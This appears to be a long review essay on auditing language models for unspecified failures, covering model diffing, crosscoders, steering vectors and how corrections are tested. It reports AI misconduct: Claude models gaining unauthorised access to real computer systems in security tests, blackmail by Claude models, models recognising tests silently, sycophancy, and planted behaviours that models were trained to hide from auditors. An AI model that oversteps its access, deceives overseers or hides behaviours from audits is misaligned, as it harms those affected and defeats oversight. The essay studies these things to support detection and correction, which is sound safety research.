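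Both methods detected that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. On held-out prompts, this description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the first method detected that the fine-tuned model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 68.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume its user was female. Both detected that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes incomplete, which were real changes but side effects of the training. A developer who corrected them would have left the assumption in place and might have concluded that the audit had worked.

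When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so a better way of comparing the answers would not have helped. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and even on suitable prompts it appeared rarely and inconsistently. Prompts about clothes or pregnancy might have revealed it, but a developer who chose them for that purpose would already suspect a problem with gender.

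The methods also found previously undocumented differences in style between two ordinary versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which nobody had planted anything. The researchers confirmed these differences by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had specified these differences in advance, but they are easy to count. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation can score the differences a method finds but cannot identify the ones it misses.

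### Comparing word probabilities

A change in a model may shift the probabilities of words that it rarely writes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these shifts by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same ordinary web text. At each position, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the method computes

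Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model.

The method records the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and the top 100 tokens at each position. If "cake" keeps appearing in the lists from these 30,000 positions, and the texts are unrelated to cakes, the fine-tuning data probably involved cakes.

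The hardest test used a model with 52 planted biases. Other researchers had taught it false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong, and had then trained it to hide these beliefs. Such biases are difficult for people to find, and in an earlier contest with a similar model, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases, without using questions aimed at any of them. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. "AI" topped the list and pointed to the theme that all the biases shared.

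About two-thirds of the biases left no recognisable trace in the word list, and the words that did match a bias were only clues to it. "Kotlin", for example, suggests a subject, but the planted belief was that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match words to biases because they had the list of 52 biases. An auditor without that list would see "math" or "Tech" and still have to work out what, if anything, the model did wrong.

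The choice of text also matters. With Spanish or multilingual text, the researchers found words for colours, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. They had not found this bias with English text alone. Diff Mining still worked when they mixed the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text, and it outperformed an earlier method based on activations. But a preference for chocolate is tied to an obvious word, whereas one-sided framing could change which facts a model mentions without making any particular word more likely across unrelated text. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting.

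### Comparing internal features

A crosscoder compares what two models represent internally. It is a network that learns a common list of features and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models on the same text. Each feature i has one vector for model A, a_i, and another for model B, b_i. The ratio

‖a_i‖ / (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

is near 1 if the feature matters only to A, near 0 if it matters only to B, and near 0.5 if both models use it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, since these help to reconstruct both models at once.

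Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model to counter this tendency. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version recovered more of those 102 than two alternatives did, but it also generally produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature may be worse than checking a false positive.

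Crosscoders also work on models from different companies. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, a crosscoder isolated a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, although nobody had specified politics as a target. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship on sensitive Chinese topics, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

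Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, as a hypothetical example, that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. But a search for features exclusive to one version might not have been enough. The earlier GPT-4o probably had some tendency to flatter already, and if the update only strengthened that tendency, the relevant feature would belong to both versions. The crosscoder also had 131,072 features, so even a small portion reserved for exclusive features leaves thousands to sort through, and someone must decide which are worth worrying about.

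Two newer tools avoid part of this work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This requires no additional training, and the paper reports that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. An auditor can read the descriptions directly, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly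 require the descriptions to be true.

### Predicting a failure before training

A developer could avoid some failures by finding them in the training data first, but reading the data may not be enough. An auditor who looked for sycophancy in the preference data that Blank and colleagues studied would have predicted that training would reduce it, but it rose. Comparing the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred answers with that of the model that wrote the rejected ones would have given a better prediction, and a developer can do this before training.

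This prediction still requires somebody to name sycophancy. To avoid that, researchers could run a pipeline like Pope and colleagues' on the two teachers and treat every difference it finds as something the new model might learn. The teachers' answers would have to include replies to users who object, because that is where they differed. The list of differences might also be very long, since the two main teachers in that study had 32 billion and 0.6 billion weights and so differed in knowledge, fluency and much else. The comparison alone would not have shown which differences the training would pass on.

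### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Researchers plant behaviours because they need to know the right answer to score a method. But a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's representations, while a natural failure may arise more diffusely. For example, no small set of training pairs accounted for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced.

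The benchmarks also favour behaviours that are easy to state, because a researcher has to describe a behaviour in a sentence or two to plant it, and a judge has to decide whether a guess matches. Experts disagree considerably about which answers are sycophantic, for example, so an investigator might correctly notice a diffuse pattern and still not describe it in a way that a developer could use. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training a model to turn questions about another model's behaviour into testable criteria, but this is a research plan with no results yet.

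In other ways planted behaviours are harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o flattered users openly. A company can also compare its model with the previous version, which the AuditBench investigator could not do. I expect the benchmark to underestimate how easily a company can find an open, frequent fault and to overestimate how easily it can find a subtle one spread over many contexts. Nobody can calculate the size of either error from planted examples.

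The comparisons of Gemini versions and edited Llama models avoid the problem of artificial behaviours, because nobody planted those differences. They show that the methods can make real discoveries. But there is no complete list of failures to check the results against, so we don't know how many the methods missed.

### Use inside AI companies

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which matters because a fluent description of an activation could be wrong.

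In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

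Methods that read only a model's text may become less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The comparisons by Pope, Kempf and their colleagues would have the same limit, because they depend on a difference appearing in the answers.

Much of the practical work Lindsey describes starts after someone has noticed a problem. The team has put a lot of effort into investigating incidents, such as attacks by Claude models on real computer systems, to find out what the models were "thinking" and what influenced their decisions. These investigations help with the second step, stating a failure accurately, and with choosing a correction, but discovering a failure that has caused no incident is a different task.

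### From discovery to removal

The experiments on AuditBench, the side-effect pipeline, Diff Mining and the two answer comparisons measured how well failures could be found. None of them corrected those failures and then tested whether they were gone, so the evidence for the fourth step has to come from elsewhere.

A developer can easily overestimate a correction by testing it on the prompts that revealed the failure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers to every one of 1,000 prompts. The developer collects ten answers to each and keeps the prompts with at least two bad answers as a test set. By chance, a prompt will qualify with probability

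1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.086.

About 86 prompts will qualify, and about 21% of the answers already collected for them will be bad. If the developer changes nothing and collects new answers to the same prompts, about 5% of those will be bad. A correction that had no effect would therefore appear to remove three-quarters of the failure.

Collecting new answers before the correction avoids this mistake. The developer also needs new prompts, because training may change the model's behavior only in situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues found this with blackmail by Claude models. However, their training on ethical advice also improved behavior in a broader audit, which is good evidence that correcting a discovered failure can help beyond the prompts that exposed it. But researchers had found the blackmail with a scenario designed to tempt the model, not with a general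 search for differences.

Running the discovery method again after the correction is a sensible check, but a clean result can mislead. In AuditBench, penalising confessions made the planted behaviours harder for the agent to find, yet all the models still showed them more strongly than the original Llama. If a developer keeps training a model until an investigator finds nothing, the model may learn to avoid whatever the investigator notices. Keeping one discovery method out of the correction process would make its result more informative.

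A corrected model may also retain knowledge or behaviour that it no longer shows. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had trained them to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who has corrected a newly discovered failure therefore needs to run the same further checks as for any other failure, including prompts that resemble the original bad data, in case the misalignment now appears only on such prompts.

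Developers may describe a failure accurately and still not remove it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the system cards, or safety reports, for earlier models, but they still occurred in later ones. The tests ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and training may have made the faults rarer than they would otherwise have been.

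## How widely have these methods been tested?

Those incidents involved commercial models working through long tasks with tools. Researchers have mostly tested steering on much smaller open-weight models that answer one question at a time.

Studies of steering tend to be broad in one respect and narrow in the others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, but mainly on word-pair tasks such as naming a country's capital. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used its new test suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods on 500 concepts, but only in two models. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in a single model. The table compares these studies with the broadest of those already described.

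| Study | Models | What the researchers steered | Answers | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 (1.5–70 billion weights) | 11 word-pair tasks, and factual accuracy in 10 models | One word or multiple choice | Known correct answers |
| Yang, Jiang and colleagues | 2 (2 and 9 billion) | 500 concepts | Written, in five languages | Judge model and standard benchmarks |
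| Ong and colleagues | 3 | About 50 behaviours, with side effects on 67 | Written | Judge model |
| *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* | 2 (8 and 20 billion) | 53 traits | Written, one turn | Judge model |
| Bas and Novak | 1 (8 billion) | 50 behaviours | Written | Judge model |
| *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | 1 (7 billion) | 36 behaviours | Choice of two options | Change in the model's scores for the two options |

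SteeringSafety used three models. None of these studies shows whether steering removes a diffuse behaviour from many different models.

### Many models, simple tasks

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether three published methods worked on models other than the few their inventors had used. Two of the methods, task vectors and function vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt lists five English words with their opposites and then gives a sixth word. The task vector is the model's activation at that point, and a developer later inserts it while the model reads a new word without any examples. A function vector is instead the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. If either method works, the steered model should do about as well without examples as the unsteered model does with five.

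The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which steering reached each share of five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 35 | 16 |

The "best settings" row probably overstates how well the method works. For a model with 32 layers, it reports the highest score from about 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, measured on only 50 word pairs.

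The original work on function vectors found that about ten attention heads were enough to build an effective vector in one model, GPT-J. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had little effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Part of the reported improvement came from a scoring mistake. One measure of truthfulness had risen from 0.41 to 0.64, but with proper probabilities it reached only 0.52. Of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, two chose the correct answer more often with DoLa, five did no better and three did worse. The method relies on factual knowledge building up gradually across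 layers, but in most of the models examined, correct and incorrect answers became likely at the same layer, so the comparison with earlier layers provided little information.

These methods differ from the difference-of-means vectors that developers would use against sycophancy, so their failure rates don't directly apply to those vectors. But success varied greatly between models even though the tasks were easy and the answers unambiguous. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures, such as the number of layers or attention heads, and found none.

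### Why some behaviours are harder to steer

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that difference-of-means vectors were unreliable. According to Braun's summary of their work, reliability depended heavily on the behaviour, some behaviours could not be steered at all, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

The later paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering moved about a third of all test cases in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest. Steering worked best when examples with and without the behaviour formed two separate groups along the steering vector. For the hardest behaviours, the groups overlapped, which partly explains the failures.

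Bas and Novak found almost no relation between separation and success (a correlation of −0.045), but they compared only the averages of the two groups. The earlier study also took account of the spread around each average, so the two results may not conflict. Suppose the averages are two units apart and the examples in each group are normally distributed. A line halfway between the averages puts only 2% of the examples on the wrong side if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 40% if it is 4. The distance is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to predict which vector is likely to work.

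It also seems harder to steer a model toward precise targets than broad ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering of Qwen-2.5-7B helped most with broadly described targets, while gains on more specific ones were smaller and less consistent. This is discouraging for a developer who wants to stop a model from quietly lowering its standards for a user's work but leave its ordinary encouragement unchanged.

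The behaviours that resist steering also differ between models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* classes a trait as steerable if the model seldom shows it unprompted but shows it more when researchers add a steering vector. By that definition, 28 of the 53 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in gpt-oss-20b. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), steering gpt-oss-20b for refusal, prompt injection or wealth-seeking almost completely broke its output. Steering usually worked in QwQ-32B but had no effect on the model's survival instinct. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests for each new model.

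### Adding a trait and removing one

Most of the studies in the table measured whether steering could produce a behaviour. Bas and Novak built a vector for each of 50 behaviours from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the results with instructing the same model to show the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed it, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Steering | Instruction |
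|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Some misaligned behaviours were among those where steering most outperformed instruction. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than instruction on hallucination, and also much higher on power-seeking and sycophancy. But its average across all the misaligned traits was only 1.9 points higher, so it must have scored lower than instruction on some of the others. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie.

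The steered answers were also much less coherent, averaging 49.3 compared with about 88 for the instructed answers, and much less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 compared with 78.6 or more. These averages seem to include very strong steering, at which coherence fell almost to zero, so a developer who chose a moderate strength would probably see smaller drops.

This experiment shows how easily somebody could make a model misbehave, but not that a developer could remove the same traits. The researchers only added vectors and never subtracted one from a model that already had the trait. Adding and removing a direction can have very different effects. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, directions that reproduced nearly all of a model's approval-seeking had little effect when the researchers deleted them.

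*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested both directions on seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For three of the behaviours, a judge model scored written answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model. The table gives the averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
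| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the score by 41%, a useful reduction but far from removal. Both subtracting and adding the hallucination vector made the answers slightly worse. Raj had selected all these vectors using two-option questions, where they did shift the model's choice as intended. Each average comes from only 24 prompts per model, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the hallucination result gives a developer no reason to expect an improvement in ordinary answers.

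### How much ability a correction costs

Raj's main experiment asked how strongly a developer can steer a model without making it less capable. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where the best effects of adding and subtracting the vector had the largest total. The next step was to choose, for each direction, the steering strength α with the largest effect that met this condition on three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag):

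lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy ≥ −ε.

Here ε is the loss the developer will accept. Raj then fixed the layer and strength and tested that setting on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed as intended and all three benchmarks still met the condition. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Accepted loss | Combinations with a usable setting at first | Survived the new questions |
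|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering had nearly the same effect on behaviour in both sets of data, raising the probability of the intended option by 12.5 points on the data used for selection and 12.4 points on the new data. Settings that failed on the new data usually did so because they no longer met the limit on lost ability.

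The one-point limit is stricter than it looks, as Raj acknowledges. The final test included 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of them, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is √(0.05/1,172), or about 0.65 percentage points. The lower confidence bound on the change is then more than one point below zero, so a harmless setting fails. Testing on more questions would help distinguish real losses from sampling error.

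Passing the three benchmarks also did not prevent losses in other abilities. With the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had just 64 questions, so only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%.

Developers should also compare steering with a written instruction, which takes almost no effort to try. SteerScope used a judge to score how clearly an answer expressed a concept, and 11 other measures to track fluency, ability and safety. No steering method in either Gemma 2 model expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written instruction without causing more side effects. The ranking depends on how much weight each side effect receives, and the test again involved adding concepts. However, steering lets a developer make a model express a concept more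 strongly than an instruction can, and adjust the strength continuously.

### New cues, datasets and languages

A correction for an unforeseen failure has to work on examples unlike those used to develop the correction. The most encouraging steering result of this kind comes from Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave three models exam questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading or an improper insider tip. They checked whether the models mentioned the cue in their written reasoning, which steering was meant to make them do.

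Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. On MMLU questions that included the professor's opinion, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the opinion from 62% to 89%. Among answers that followed the opinion, the share that did not mention it fell from 31% to 5%. The model still chose the suggested option about as often as before.

Where steering worked, a vector built from one cue did about as well on other cues as vectors built for those cues, and the same was true across three sets of questions. Some vectors built in settings where steering had no effect worked in other settings. A vector trained to make the model resolve to consider any hints in the problem, without naming a particular one, worked about as well as the rest.

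This suggests that a fairly general description can cover forms nobody listed. But all four cues were short insertions that pointed to a wrong option, and the researchers had trained even the general vector on prompts containing them. Raj's test of sycophancy involved a larger change, between questions about language-processing research and questions about politics, in both directions. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median share of that effect that remained on the other subject was 46.5%.

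The main evidence on languages comes from SteerScope, in which Yang, Jiang and colleagues applied steering vectors built from English examples to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-means method added a concept about as strongly as it did in English. But it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much, by about 0.6 points on a two-point scale compared with about 0.26 in English. A developer who checked only whether the vector still added the concept in Korean would miss this loss of quality.

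### From small models to large ones

A larger model may detect when steering pushes it off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, although the steering was still active.

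With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion weights. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between models. They also counted only recoveries that the model announced in words.

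This finding is weak evidence about whether a large model would resist steering against flattery. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic beginning of an answer, it restarted even more often than the steered model. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart without steering. An answer with less flattery is still on topic, so it may not trigger one. The researchers did not test steering on safety-relevant behaviour. Even when steering pushed the 70B model toward irrelevant topics, over 96% of its answers contained no successful restart.

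Other comparisons of size conflict:

- *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The smaller one gave significantly better results in 8 of 16 configurations and the larger one in 2.
- In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the average effect of steering rose about 3.4 times between the smallest Pythia model and the largest, which has 6.9 billion weights, but levelled off after 2.8 billion.
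- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering could change which tool a model called in every instruction-trained model with at least 4 billion weights, though larger models were not always easier to steer.
- A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an informal test in which larger Gemma 3 models became incoherent before steering could make them misidentify a bird.

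The results may conflict partly because the targets differ. Nothing strongly inclines a model toward one tool over another, but it may store a well-known fact in too many places for a single vector to override. Sycophancy could resemble either case, so these results don't support a prediction for the largest models.

Published uses of steering in leading commercial models are mostly diagnostic. One is the experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes as part of Anthropic's assessment before release. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment in which steering against test recognition made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These experiments show that steering can change a frontier model's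 behaviour, but its purpose in both was to reveal faults, not to remove them.

Anthropic also planned to use steering in a product. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would steer Claude Fable 5 in a narrow set of cases to keep it from helping to develop frontier models, and that users would not be told when this happened. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and now visibly switches such requests to another model. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. The plan suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical at the scale of a product, but it targeted a defined category of request rather than a diffuse fault.

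### Evidence for filters and fine-tuning

Developers have tested filters and fine-tuning on much more capable models. Anthropic tried its Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic and against determined attackers, but they are designed to detect narrow, well-defined harms. Tests of fine-tuning cover more behaviours and include OpenAI's 53 benchmarks and the 26 evaluations of covert actions in o3 and o4-mini. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, while discouraging or moralising "wet blanket" answers increased slightly. That comparison is closer to ordinary use than most steering experiments, but because it involves two whole models, it can't show which part of the training helped. Outside researchers also usually can't repeat a company's training, although they can repeat a steering experiment on an open model.

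### The missing tests

Judge models scored most of the written answers in these steering studies, and people rarely checked the scores. Raj did not compare the judge's scores with human ratings. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a psychologist rated whether 17 traits were desirable in a clinician, but gpt-oss-20b scored the answers, including its own. McKenzie and colleagues compared human ratings with the scores of a judge meant to also detect unannounced recoveries. On the judge's highest-scoring examples, its scores averaged 8.2 and the human ratings averaged 3.3, so they didn't use it for their results.

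None of the studies in the table measured how steering affected the model's users, although Conlon and Schwardmann found that slanted answers do not always lead to worse decisions. A useful trial would randomly assign users to a steered or unsteered model and follow their decisions for weeks.

Long conversations need separate tests because small faults accumulate. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, steering increased the share of looping or incoherent reasoning by two to three percentage points. If steering broke 2.5% of answers in ordinary use, each independently, a conversation with 50 answers would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.975⁵⁰) of containing at least one broken answer. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a model may copy an earlier mistake or recover from it. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models while a user pressured them over several turns, but one conversation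 about a false belief is much simpler than months of personal advice.

These methods also have not been tested on kinds of failure that their designers did not have in mind, which is the most important test for unspecified failures. Raj withheld new questions about a known behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues withheld particular cues for a known type of failure. OpenAI and Apollo Research went further by having different people build the training tasks and the evaluations, but the training principles already ruled out covert actions in general.

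An independent test would need two teams. One would collect planted and natural failures and keep the list secret while the other applied a general correction. The first team would measure each failure before and after the correction, including in unusual contexts. The precision of the estimated success rate would depend more on the number of failures than on the number of model answers. If the correction removed 7 out of 10 failures, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar failures would run from about 35% to 93%. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, the teams would need about 96 failures, while AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours.
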